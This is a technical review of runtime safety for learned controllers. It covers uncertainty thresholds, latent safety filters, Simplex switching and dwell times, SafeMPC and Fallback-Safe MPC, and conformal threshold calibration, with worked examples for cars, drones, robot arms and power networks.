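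After training, the car considered only actions whose ten estimates had a spread, relative to their mean, below 0.2. Among these it chose the one with the highest mean. If no action qualified, it gave way, braking at up to 10 m/s² instead of the usual 5. The threshold came from familiar test episodes, where the relative spread of the chosen action averaged 0.04 and had a 99th percentile of 0.15.

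In traffic like that of the training episodes, the car still collided occasionally without a threshold on the spread, but it had no collisions in the test episodes with one. Before one of the collisions without the threshold, the spread rose clearly while the car was failing to brake. The threshold can therefore also detect situations that are merely rare in training.

During training, the other cars moved at 8 to 12 m/s. When the team set them to fixed speeds between 10 and 20 m/s, the threshold prevented most collisions but not all, and the controlled car fell back on giving way more often as the speeds rose. In one case, another car approached at 20 m/s and the ensemble predicted that the controlled car would cross ahead of it. As the controlled car neared the last point where it could stop, the ensemble's spread exceeded the threshold for every action, so the car gave way.

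Sampling suits training in the simulator, and switching to the backup suits driving in traffic. A simulated collision only reduces the reward, so the controller can sample randomly to collect varied experience. In traffic, the car needs to respond predictably when the controller is uncertain. The evidence is experimental, however. Each evaluation used 100 test episodes, and no collisions in 100 episodes is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

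Nobody verified the fallback either. Braking at 10 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of about 1, more than the best road in the braking example offers. A car travelling at 10 m/s stops in 5 m at that braking rate, but needs 12.5 m at 4 m/s². Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg acknowledge that guaranteeing safety with a learned method is difficult and that designers often put a separate safety layer underneath. They suggest their criterion could reduce how often such a layer has to act.

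### Treating uncertainty as an obstacle

A plain threshold triggers the backup only once the uncertainty score is high. By then the plant may be in an unfamiliar state, where a backup that relies on the same learned model is unreliable too. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a filter designed to act earlier by steering around uncertainty as if it were a physical obstacle.

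UNISafe works on the latent state $z$ of a camera-based model. A classifier $\ell(z)$ is negative in known failures, such as a toppled block. The uncertainty $u$ is the Jensen–Rényi divergence of an ensemble that predicts the next latent state. UNISafe adds $u$ to the state and defines a margin

$$m(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the uncertainty threshold and $\kappa$ a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$.

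The next step is a reachability calculation over this enlarged state. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, the value of a state is

$$V(z,u) = \min\Big\{m(z,u),\; \max_a V(z',u')\Big\},$$

where $(z',u')$ is the predicted state after action $a$. This is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. A negative value means that, according to the model, the robot can no longer avoid both failure and excessive uncertainty. When a proposed action leads to a state whose value is close to zero or below it, the filter substitutes the action with the highest value. The switch therefore happens while the model still predicts a way back to familiar states.

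Seo and colleagues compared several uncertainty measures on a simulated car for which they could compute the exact safe set. None of the 1,000 training trajectories entered the unsafe region, so the filter had to infer that region from uncertainty alone. They scored each measure by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states. The Jensen–Rényi divergence scored 0.94, a measure of total uncertainty that also includes noise scored 0.93, and a measure of noise alone scored 0.83.

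Estimating how common a latent state was in the training data scored 0.77, while estimating how common the state and action were together scored 0.92. The state-only estimate probably scored lower because of the drift towards familiar latent states described earlier. In one example, the imagined car drove into an obstacle and then jumped to a safe position. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

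In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The results below come from 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Failures | Unfinished | Safe successes | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7% |
| Also Jensen–Rényi divergence | 20% | 8% | 72% | 38% |
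| Also total uncertainty | 18% | 28% | 54% | 51% |

Adding the divergence removed a third of the remaining failures, but the filter intervened five times as often. Using total uncertainty reduced failures slightly further, but the main drawback was that the robot finished the task less often, and its success rate was lower than without a filter. On a real arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 command sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures only.

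The robot in Seo and colleagues' work still fails in one attempt out of five. It has no safety certificate, and they do not claim one. Their statistical assurance covers the detection of unfamiliar transitions, and its calibrated threshold limits false alarms on familiar data but does not limit missed detections. The value function and the fallback policy are both learned approximations.

### Results from a laboratory robot and a power network

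*SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) used rule B for a robot that handles glassware in a chemistry laboratory. The main controllers were ensembles of up to 15 networks trained to imitate demonstrations, and the backup was a simple rule-based controller. The team used successful runs to set a variance threshold for each of the seven action components. Because grasping causes brief spikes in variance, the backup took over only if more than two components each crossed their threshold at least eight times within about ten steps.

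Waiting for repeated crossings made the alarm much more accurate. The F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected and the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.67 with one crossing to about 0.9 with eight. An alarm that always sounds would also score 0.67 if half the runs were failures. Waiting for the eighth crossing delays the alarm by at least 0.14 s at 50 control steps per second, enough time for a car at 20 m/s to travel 2.8 m.

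In the simulated pick-and-place task with ten networks, switching raised the success rate from 69% to 86% at the loosest threshold and to 96% and 97% at the two stricter ones. Safety improved less consistently. When lifting an object, the ten-network ensemble caused no drops or dangerous tilts without switching, but these occurred in 0.7% of runs with switching at the loosest threshold. Jones and colleagues saw the backup take over at awkward moments and tip the object. Both of rule B's problems occurred in the insertion task. A slightly misplaced vial sometimes scored too low to trigger the switch, and the backup could not recover a vial that had already toppled out of its rack.

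Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, studied a simulated local electricity network with generators, batteries and solar panels. During training, actions with high epistemic uncertainty scores received a bonus to encourage exploration. In deployment, a high score instead triggered a fallback, an optimisation program that finds the cheapest settings within the modelled network limits for the current time step.

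To set the threshold, Zhang collected states in which the learned controller did much worse than a reference policy and chose the value that would trigger the fallback in 90% of them. The fallback took over in 75.8% of the separate test episodes. It removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost in critical states and recovered 90.7% of the lost reward. With a looser threshold, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess cost.

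These figures overstate the score's contribution, because the fallback ran most of the time. If the fallback had taken over a random 75.8% of episodes and closed the gap in each, it would have removed about 76% of the excess cost. The score contributed the difference between the actual reduction and this random baseline, about 18 percentage points, or 26 at the looser setting.

The epistemic score ranked harm better than standard novelty detectors, which were about as good at recognising unfamiliar conditions. Its rank correlation with excess constraint cost was 0.46, compared with at most 0.11 for the detectors. An unusual day on the network is often harmless, so a trigger based on novelty alone would cause many unnecessary switches. The fallback considers only one time step, so it could, for example, empty a battery that the network needs an hour later. Zhang does not prove a recoverable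 region for the fallback.

### How many safe actions a filter has to refuse

Any filter can reduce its misses by refusing more actions. Mootz and colleagues measured how much needless refusal comes from the latent state the filter reads. They grouped recorded transitions into cells with similar latent states and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

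A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject a hazard only by rejecting everything else in its cell. If a cell holds 30 safe transitions and one hazard, the filter must reject all 30 safe transitions to reject the hazard. To reject every recorded hazard, it must therefore reject at least the share of safe transitions given by the overlap, and it achieves this minimum by rejecting only the cells that contain hazards. A finer classifier may separate transitions within a cell, but no classifier can separate two situations that the encoder maps to the same latent state.

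Mootz and colleagues compared three filters in a simulated maze, where a planner pushed a ball towards a goal and the backup braked it. The maze contained a randomly placed block that appeared only in the camera images. They calibrated all three filters to accept 2% of hazards.

| Latent state that the filter reads | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
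| The planner's own | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Planner's model retrained with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The separate encoder cut these rates to 6% and 1%. The other two filters had even fewer wall contacts, largely because they stopped the ball before it had moved far.

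The planner's latent state no longer represented the block. In all 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, its filter gave the same decision for both scenes. The filter still met the calibration target, accepting 1.8% of all hazards, because most hazards involved walls. A filter can therefore meet a limit on average misses while failing to detect one kind of obstacle, so a reviewer should ask for the miss rate for each kind of hazard.

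These results come from one maze and one planner, and the calibration used random actions, which may differ from those a planner proposes. Still, they suggest that a designer whose filter rejects too many actions can easily improve it by giving the filter its own encoder before loosening the threshold.

### When to hand control back

A backup that stays in control permanently can defeat the purpose of the plant. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the original Simplex architecture, the performance controller stayed off after a switch until a person re-enabled it. One of the paper's test cases is an artificial pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes. Its backup turns off the insulin pump, which prevents dangerously low blood sugar, but the patient cannot go without insulin indefinitely.

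Switching to the backup can also produce measurements that show the backup is no longer needed. Suppose the braking car keeps all three models, starts full braking at 50 m, and the true deceleration is 8 m/s². After half a second, its speed is 16 m/s, it has 41 m left, and its measurements have ruled out the models with decelerations of 4 and 6 m/s². It needs 16 m to stop, so the performance controller could resume under rule A.

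Returning control too readily causes a different problem. Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, note that rapid switching can make the state grow without limit even if each controller is stable by itself. A small example shows how. Let the state be a pair of deviations $(x, y)$ that should both go to zero, and let the closed loop under each controller be

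$$\text{controller 1: } (x,y) \to (0.5x + 2y,\; 0.5y), \qquad \text{controller 2: } (x,y) \to (0.5x,\; 2x + 0.5y).$$

Either controller alone eventually brings both deviations to zero. But if the state starts at $(0,1)$ and the controllers alternate at every step, it reaches $(1, 4.25)$ after two steps, $(4.5, 19.1)$ after four, and $(20.2, 85.5)$ after six. The state grows because each controller temporarily enlarges one deviation before reducing it, and the switch always comes during the enlargement. If each controller instead keeps control for at least five steps at a time, the state shrinks overall during each turn and goes to zero.

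Such a minimum stay is called a dwell time. If a controller limits the size of the state after $k$ steps to $\kappa(1-\gamma)^k$ times its initial size, with $0 < \gamma < 1$, a stay of $\tau$ steps shrinks the state whenever $\kappa(1-\gamma)^\tau < 1$. For $\kappa = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, this requires at least 22 steps. Requiring only a minimum average dwell time allows some quick switches.

Calculating a dwell time usually requires a known plant. Abbaszadeh Chekan and colleagues instead estimate the dwell time from a confidence set while learning linear models. Compared with a controller that knows the models, the expected extra cost after $n_s$ switches is of order $n_s^{3/4}$, plus a term for switches that tend to raise the cost of later ones. Ignoring that term, the bound on the extra cost per switch halves when there are 16 times as many switches. Their algorithm may delay any switch,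 but a safety monitor must switch to the backup immediately and may delay only the return.

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) apply the delay only when switching from the backup to the learned controller. Their delivery robot has to stay within 1 m of its planned path. The learned controller regains control only if its next action keeps the robot in the safe region and the backup has been in charge for at least the dwell time.

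Hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for switching to the backup and returning, can have the same effect. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a suitable gap between the thresholds enforces a minimum time between switches. For example, if the decision score changes by at most 0.05 per second, it needs at least two seconds to cross the gap between thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1. A timer is more dependable for an ensemble's score, which can jump from one camera image to the next.

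Under rule A, no switching pattern can take the plant out of its recoverable region, because the proof does not depend on which controller acted before. Phan and colleagues state that their choice of return rule does not affect safety. Rapid switching can still keep the plant from settling or wear out its brakes. Under rule B, rapid switching can also be dangerous, because a score threshold does not necessarily keep the state within any bounds.

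### Neural Simplex: returning control and retraining

Phan and colleagues require that control never return in a state where the monitor would immediately switch again. They also propose two stricter return conditions. The first returns control if simulating the plant under the neural controller for several steps triggers no new switch. The pancreas experiment simulates 10 steps. The second requires the state to be far enough from the switching boundary. The published formula takes the largest distance to the boundary when it should take the smallest, but the experiment with this condition uses a correct version based on distance sensors.

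In that experiment, a small rover drives to a target among obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. At top speed, the backup takes over if the rover would be less than 0.41 m from the nearest obstacle at the next step, and it returns control once that distance is at least 0.81 m. Crossing the 0.4 m between these thresholds takes at least half a second, or five control steps. The backup brakes to a stop, picks a safe direction at random and drives that way until the return condition holds. If it only braked, the rover could stay stopped beside an obstacle forever.

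Returning control to the performance controller makes more sense if it has learned from its mistake. While the backup is in control, the performance controller, a neural network, keeps proposing actions that are not carried out. A program simulates each proposed action for one step, assigns a large penalty if the action would have taken the system out of the recoverable region, and retrains the network on the result.

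The backup took over in 456 of the rover's 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points. Retraining reduced the number of runs with an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training with 3 million more samples helped less. Partway through retraining, after 20,000 updates, the average reward was slightly worse than before retraining, so a designer should test a partly retrained network before giving it more freedom.

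For the pancreas, the team deliberately started with a poorly trained network, which reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 updates, it did so in none. The certificate used for both results covers only low blood sugar, because turning off the pump cannot lower high blood sugar.

In a pendulum task, networks trained only on the backup's corrected actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own rejected proposals did so in none. The corrections alone did not show the network that its proposals were bad. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) nevertheless recommends retraining on the backup's actions, because this requires no simulation. A designer who retrains this way should therefore check that the network's own proposals improve.

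Under rule A, as in any Simplex architecture, a new network can take over without a new proof. Under rule B, a designer who retrains the ensemble that produces the score during operation has to recalibrate the threshold before relying on it again, because retraining can change the score's scale. Zhang found that raw scores were not comparable between separately trained ensembles and set a new threshold for each one.

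## Planning so that a safe fallback always remains available

Rule A needs a recoverable region for every model in the confidence set, and these regions are hard to compute for most plants. A planner needs only one small set of states that is easy to prove safe, such as a car at rest. At every step, it looks for a path from the present state back to that set. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, explains that verifying such a path removes the need to compute the largest set in which the plant could stay forever.

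These planners use model predictive control (MPC), which makes a new plan at every step. A designer can account for epistemic uncertainty by penalizing it in the objective, tightening the constraints or storing a fallback plan.

A penalty discourages uncertain actions but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the braking car earns one point for every metre it delays braking and loses $P$ times the posterior probability of a collision. Braking at 33.3 m instead of 50 m earns 16.7 points and raises the probability of a collision by 0.1, so the car takes this risk whenever $P$ is below 167. The designer can raise $P$, but a large enough reward will still outweigh the penalty.

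Tightened constraints forbid the risky actions. If the margin covers the error of every plausible model, the plan is safe up to its horizon, but that horizon may be too short. A planner that looks only 1 s ahead can meet its constraints without slowing down until the obstacle is about 20 m away, even if it assumes the worst-case braking of 4 m/s². But the car needs 50 m to stop, so by then no plan can prevent the crash, even though every earlier plan met its constraints.

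The safety proof needs recursive feasibility, which means that if a valid plan exists now, one will also exist at every later step. A stored fallback plan provides this. The planner accepts an action only if it starts a complete plan that ends in the set of states from which the backup is proved safe, and it keeps that plan until it finds a new one. The constraints must still be tightened so that the stored plan works under every plausible model. A penalty in the planner's objective can make the behaviour smoother, but it adds nothing to the proof.

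### The braking car in steps of 0.1 s

The car travels at 20 m/s, so it covers 2 m per step. At each step the planner tests one candidate plan, which is to hold the speed for one more step and then brake fully until the car stops. The plan is valid if the car would stop in time when braking at 4 m/s², the worst value in the confidence set.

| Distance left | Distance after one more step | Distance needed at 4 m/s² | Result |
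|---|---|---|---|
| 54 m | 52 m | 50 m | holds speed and stores the new plan |
| 52 m | 50 m | 50 m | holds speed and stores the new plan |
| 50 m | 48 m | 50 m | rejects the new plan and runs the stored one |

The plan stored at 52 m was to hold the speed for 0.1 s and then brake. The car has now carried out the first part, and the remainder is the braking it needs at 50 m. The car doesn't have to compute anything at that moment, so it would stop in time even if the planning software had crashed.

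If a car has no stored plan and reacts one step later, at 48 m, it hits the obstacle at 4 m/s on the most slippery road. Its state at 48 m is still acceptable but no longer recoverable. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) says that confusing acceptable states with recoverable ones is a common error in applied work, and that a monitor that waits for a state that is no longer recoverable always reacts too late.

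### SafeMPC: planning a return under an uncertain model

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea for plants with partly unknown dynamics. Its algorithm, SafeMPC, predicts the next state as $h(x,u) + g(x,u)$, where $h$ is a known model and $g$ is its unknown error, which a Gaussian process learns from data. The designer supplies a backup controller and its recoverable region $R$. For a car on a motorway, the backup might be a simple controller that keeps the car near the centre of its lane at low speed.

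The planner starts from the measured state and computes a sequence of sets $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_T$ that should contain the plant at each future step. To get from one set to the next, it

1. moves the set according to a linear approximation of $h$,
2. widens it by the Gaussian-process bound $\beta\sigma$,
3. widens it again to cover the error of the linear approximation and the variation of $g$ within the set, and
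4. encloses the result in an ellipsoid, which keeps the next calculation manageable.

The plan includes feedback that steers the plant back towards the centre of each set, because otherwise the sets quickly become too large to use. A plan is valid if its actions respect the actuator limits and

$$S_k \subseteq C \;\text{ for } k = 1,\dots,T-1, \qquad S_T \subseteq R,$$

where $C$ is the set of acceptable states. If the optimiser finds a valid plan, the controller applies its first action and stores the rest. If not, the controller takes the next action from the old plan and adds the backup controller at the end.

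Koller and colleagues prove that if a plant starts in $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ all states it visits are acceptable and all actions stay within their limits. The proof is an induction over stored plans, like the one for the black-box Simplex architecture. It remains valid as the model learns because, with probability $1-\delta$, the Gaussian-process bound holds at all times simultaneously. New data can therefore change which plans the optimiser finds, but they do not invalidate a plan that an earlier bound covered. The safety argument does not require the optimiser to always find a new plan, and Koller and colleagues do not prove that it will.

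Planning a short return to safety is often a poor way to choose actions that perform well. SafeMPC can therefore optimise a second, longer plan for performance and require only that both plans share their first action or first few actions. The performance plan can use any prediction method, even a rough one, because the safety proof depends only on the return plan.

Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum that had to stay near upright while the controller collected informative data. One-step plans allowed little exploration because the pendulum could move only one step outside $R$. Four-step plans worked best. With five steps, the last predicted set was so large that the planner became too cautious. For every plan length above one, adding the performance plan yielded more information. The experiments used a fixed multiplier $\beta = 2$ instead of the larger value the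 theory can require, so the theorem does not cover them.

### Why cautious MPC lacks this guarantee

A common alternative, often called cautious MPC, uses chance constraints, which require each predicted state to be acceptable with at least a stated probability. These methods usually approximate the predicted state by a normal distribution and pass its mean and variance from step to step. Koller and colleagues note that these methods often work well but do not guarantee safety, because they propagate uncertainty only approximately. Unlike earlier methods, SafeMPC does not assume that model errors are independent.

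That assumption can make the planner badly underestimate the collision risk in the braking example. The posterior for the deceleration has a mean of 7 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1.3 m/s². If the planner treats the deceleration as an independent draw at every 0.1 s step, high and low values mostly cancel out over the stop. It then predicts a stopping distance of 28.6 m with a standard deviation of only about 1.2 m, which puts the collision risk of braking at 31 m at about 2%. The actual risk is 40%, because the road does not change from step to step. Cautious MPC is still a sensible choice for SafeMPC's performance plan, where such a mistake only reduces performance.

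### Successors from 2025 and 2026

SafeMPC's predicted sets can grow explosively. The linear approximation's error rises with the square of the set's size, so a larger set produces a larger error, which enlarges the next set. For example, if the half-width $r$ starts at 0 and grows by $0.1 + 0.5r^2$ at each step, it is 0.7 after five steps and 43 after ten. In *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025) found that SafeMPC's sets diverged after about 1 s for a simulated drone near the ground.

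Their own method kept the sets bounded over the whole 7.5 s plan. It uses a distance measure and a feedback law, both computed in advance, under which nearby trajectories converge. The size $r$ of the predicted set then follows one simple equation,

$$\dot r = -(\rho - L)\,r + G\,w + E,$$

where $\rho$ is the rate at which the feedback pulls trajectories together, $L$ limits how strongly the unknown dynamics can push them apart, $w$ is the Gaussian-process error bound, $G$ scales its effect and $E$ covers outside disturbances. If $\rho$ exceeds $L$ and $w$ is bounded, the set cannot grow without limit. With $\rho - L = 2$ and $Gw + E = 0.4$, for instance, $r$ settles at 0.2. For some plants no suitable distance measure and feedback law may turn up, and then the method does not apply.

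Dubied and colleagues also prove recursive feasibility while the model keeps learning. This is difficult because new data shift the predicted mean as well as shrinking the error bound, so the new interval may extend beyond the old one. Suppose the old interval was 4 to 8 and the new one is 3.5 to 6. Both contain the true value with the stated joint probability, so the planner can use their overlap, 4 to 6, and the bound never widens. The planner can also keep predicting with a combination of old means, so the previous plan remains a valid choice. In the drone simulation, learning during flight reduced the tracking cost by 9%. As in Koller's experiments, the team set the multiplier by hand, this time to 3.

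*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) addresses SafeMPC's computing time instead. It replaces the exact Gaussian process with a fixed number of sine and cosine functions and adds a term to the error bound to cover the approximation error. Computing time then barely depends on the amount of data collected, and on a simulated pendulum the controller explored about as well as with the exact method. The probability of staying safe is at least $1 - n\delta$ for $n$ state variables, or at least 0.90 for the pendulum with $\delta = 0.05$.

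These experiments did use a multiplier calculated from the theory. But the calculation requires a limit on how rough the unknown function is, and the team estimated that limit from noise-free samples of the model error, which can't be obtained from a real plant. The test was also mild, because the pendulum mass in the known model was off by only 0.7%.

Other work extends the approach to different models. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) proves recursive feasibility and safety with probability at least $1-\delta$ for a recurrent network. The method's estimate of the safe region can only grow as data arrive, so old plans remain valid. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) aims for safety at all future steps, but states its error bound for each state separately, which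 would be too weak for the proof. The standard multipliers it refers to give the joint bound that the proof needs.

### Fallback-Safe MPC: when the controller loses part of the state

SafeMPC assumes exact measurements and uncertain dynamics. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) instead assumes that the dynamics are known up to a bounded disturbance, but that a neural network has to estimate part of the state from camera images. In unfamiliar conditions, such as heavy rain, this estimate can be wrong by any amount. Other sensors remain reliable but do not reveal the full state. A drone, for example, may still have reliable measurements of its speed and tilt but not of its position.

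The backup must then keep the plant safe using only the reliable measurement $y = q(x)$. Sinha and colleagues call a set $R$ of acceptable states a recovery set if some policy $\pi_R$ satisfies

$$f(x, \pi_R(q(x)), w) \in R \quad \text{for every } x \in R \text{ and every allowed disturbance } w.$$

This is the earlier definition of a recoverable region, with a restriction on what the backup may measure. A drone in flight is usually outside such a set, but a drone that has landed in a field with its motors off is in one because it no longer needs a camera to avoid collisions.

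The designer also chooses an error set $E$. The estimate $\hat x$ counts as reliable while the error $x - \hat x$ lies in $E$, and a perception fault occurs when the error leaves $E$. A monitor raises an alarm when it detects a fault.

At every step the planner optimises a nominal plan $u_0, \dots, u_T$ for the task and a fallback plan $u^F_0, \dots, u^F_T$ that uses only $y$. To check the fallback plan, it starts with $\hat S_0 = \{\hat x_t\}$ and computes the estimates that could follow:

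$$\hat S_{k+1} = \{\, f(\hat x + e,\; u^F_k(q(\hat x + e)),\; w) - e' \;:\; \hat x \in \hat S_k,\; e, e' \in E,\; w \in W \,\}.$$

Here $W$ contains the allowed disturbances, $e$ is the present estimation error and $e'$ the next one. Adding every error in $E$ to every estimate in $\hat S_k$ gives $S_k$, the set of possible true states. The two plans have to satisfy

$$S_k \subseteq C \;\text{ for } k = 0,\dots,T, \qquad S_{T+1} \subseteq R, \qquad u_0(\hat x_t) = u^F_0(y_t),$$

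and the fallback actions must stay within the actuator limits throughout.

The last condition makes both plans begin with the same action. The controller has to take that action before it can detect whether the camera will fail by the next step. Because the plans share the action, the plant will be in a state from which the rest of the fallback plan can be followed, whether or not the camera fails. After that, the two plans may differ completely, with one flying on to the destination and the other landing.

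The full algorithm is short:

1. While there is no alarm, the controller solves the planning problem, applies the shared first action and stores the fallback plan.
2. At the first alarm, it stops using the camera estimate and runs the remaining $T$ actions of the fallback plan stored one step earlier.
3. It then follows $\pi_R$ for the rest of the run.

For linear plants with linear constraints, the size of the predicted sets does not depend on the chosen plan, so a program can compute the tightened constraints in advance. This leaves a convex quadratic problem that standard solvers handle quickly. For nonlinear plants, Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the plan on randomly sampled disturbances and errors. This check is approximate because the samples can miss the worst case, and the theorem below does not apply to it.

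### The recursive-feasibility theorem

The theorem assumes that the planning problem has a solution at the first step, with no alarm yet, and that the estimation error stays in $E$ at every step before the alarm, so the monitor must raise the alarm no later than the first fault. The fallback plan must be allowed to use the recovery policy. $R$ must also be invariant for the estimates in normal operation, meaning that if the estimate is in $R$ and the controller applies $\pi_R$, every possible next state and next estimate is in $R$. Under these assumptions, a solution exists at every step before the alarm, and the plant satisfies all its constraints at every step before and after it.

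For the steps before the alarm, the proof builds a new plan by removing the action already carried out from the old fallback plan and appending $\pi_R$. The new estimate is one of those the planner had predicted, so each new set $S_k$ lies inside the old set $S_{k+1}$. The old sets were acceptable and ended in $R$, and $\pi_R$ keeps the final set there. The new plan is therefore a valid solution, though usually not the best one.

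For the steps after the alarm, the published proof relies on a lemma that assumes reliable estimates throughout, which is false once the camera has failed. The result still holds because the fallback plan does not use the estimates, so the plant would move in exactly the same way if they had become perfect after the last reliable step. The lemma applies to that hypothetical case because $E$ contains zero error.

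The theorem is deterministic, so all the statistical uncertainty is in its assumption that the monitor does not miss the first fault. Sinha and colleagues calibrate a monitor to detect that fault and test it on a simulated taxiing aircraft.

### Two drone simulations

Both simulations use a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with a step of 0.15 s and wind that can push it sideways at about 0.33 m/s. The camera normally locates the drone to within 5 cm in each direction. After the fault, it reports random positions up to 10 m from the origin. The planner has a perfect monitor, so these runs test the planning but not the detection.

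In one task, the drone tries to land using its camera. The recovery policy stabilises the tilt and climbs, and the recovery set consists of states high enough for the drone to fly away safely. The comparison method is an ordinary robust MPC, which allows for the 5 cm error but not for a fault. When the camera fails after ten steps, this controller keeps using the false positions and the drone crashes. Fallback-Safe MPC aborts the landing and makes the drone climb away.

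The other task shows why the fallback must be planned before the fault. The drone must cross a 2 m wide road to reach a point on the far side, inside a box with walls and a ceiling. Without its camera it cannot avoid the walls indefinitely, so the recovery policy is to land and stay down. It cannot land on the road, which leaves separate landing areas on the right and left. The planner solves the problem once for each area and uses the valid solution with the lower objective value.

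The drone starts with a plan to land on the right. As it nears the road, it slows because it must be able to reach a landing area within 11 steps (1.65 s) from every point on its path. It crosses once the planner finds a fallback that reaches the left side. The comparison controller flies the same route without this restriction and computes a landing only after the fault, starting from the last good estimate. By then the nominal controller has flown the drone into a state from which no software could reach a safe landing, and it comes down on the road.

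*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a drone system that identifies possible landing sites during normal flight, which saves time when it has to plan a path to one after an alarm. But a stored list of sites does not keep the drone within reach of any of them, so a designer who wants to prove that the drone can always reach one still has to restrict its normal flight.

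The road task does not quite satisfy the theorem's assumptions. A drone that has landed 1 m from the middle of the road may appear to be at 0.95 m, so the estimate can leave $R$ even though the drone has not moved. Sinha and colleagues therefore also start the fallback whenever the planner finds no solution, a fix they take from SafeMPC. Safety then requires only that the true state stays in $R$. The drone might land when nothing is wrong, but they did not see this in their simulations.

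### Computing time, caution and the way back

Planning at every step takes a lot of computation. In Dubied and colleagues' drone simulation, one solver iteration took 51 ms on a laptop without learning and 89 ms with it. The control step was 150 ms and the solver could use up to 50 iterations, so with learning, even two iterations would have taken too long on a real drone.

A controller with a stored plan can treat a late answer like a failed search, so the delay need not be dangerous. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists three options for when a car's planner runs out of time: the solver's latest intermediate solution if it passes a safety check, a section of the previous plan, or a stopping plan that a separate computer prepares in parallel. In SafeMPC, the rest of the previous plan needs no new check because the proof already covers it. Fallback-Safe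 MPC could also follow its stored plan for one step and then try again, as long as the estimate is still reliable, so that a drone wouldn't have to land because of one slow calculation.

In Fallback-Safe MPC, a larger uncertainty set $E$ makes normal operation more cautious, while a smaller one makes the fallback start more often. If the designer allows for a 3 m error in the braking car's distance estimate, for example, the car has to brake when the estimate reads 53 m. Allowing for only 1 m lets the car wait until 51 m, but every error between 1 m and 3 m then counts as a fault. The collision rate alone does not reveal a poor choice of $E$, so Zhong and colleagues want developers to report how often the fallback runs as well.

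SafeMPC and Fallback-Safe MPC differ most in what happens after the fallback starts. SafeMPC keeps searching for a valid plan and resumes normal control as soon as it finds one. The braking car can therefore drive on, as under rule A, once its measurements show that the true deceleration is 8 m/s². Fallback-Safe MPC never resumes normal control, so after a brief camera fault the same car would stop 25 m short of the obstacle and stay there. Sinha and colleagues leave the return to normal control to future work because their statistical analysis covers only the first fault. The planner itself could restart from any state with a reliable estimate and a valid pair of plans.

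After a recovery manoeuvre, the driving system *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks its normal planner's proposals again and resumes normal driving if one passes. Otherwise it plans another recovery, and if no plan passes, it brakes without a verified plan. Resuming is more practical for a car in traffic than stopping permanently, but the checks are reliable only if the observations they use are. After a camera fault, the controller would need independent evidence that the camera works again before resuming.

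## Setting the threshold: false alarms, misses and what calibration proves

The proof for Fallback-Safe MPC assumes that the monitor raises the alarm no later than the first perception fault. None of the uncertainty scores described so far guarantees this. An ensemble's disagreement, for example, can be eight times smaller than the error. Conformal calibration, a statistical method, turns any score into an alarm with a known error rate, provided the designer has recorded the right kind of examples.

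### Ranking recorded scores

Suppose a test team has recorded nine drives on slippery roads in which the car's model overestimated the deceleration by at least 1 m/s². For each drive, the team notes the uncertainty score at 50 m from the obstacle, the last point at which full braking is sure to stop the car in time. In ascending order, the scores are 0.31, 0.42, 0.44, 0.52, 0.58, 0.63, 0.71, 0.77 and 0.90.

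A tenth drive of the same kind now takes place. If the ten drives could equally well have happened in any order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, so it is the lowest of the ten with probability 1/10. An alarm that sounds at 0.31 or above therefore misses the new drive with probability 10%. With a threshold of 0.42, the probability is 20%. For $N$ recorded scores without ties, the rule is

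$$P(\text{new score is below the } k\text{-th lowest recorded score}) = \frac{k}{N+1}.$$

Exchangeability is the condition that every order is equally likely. It holds if the drives are independent samples from the same conditions. It fails if the roads become more slippery from one drive to the next. It also fails for successive steps of a single drive, because their scores depend on each other. The team therefore records only one score per drive.

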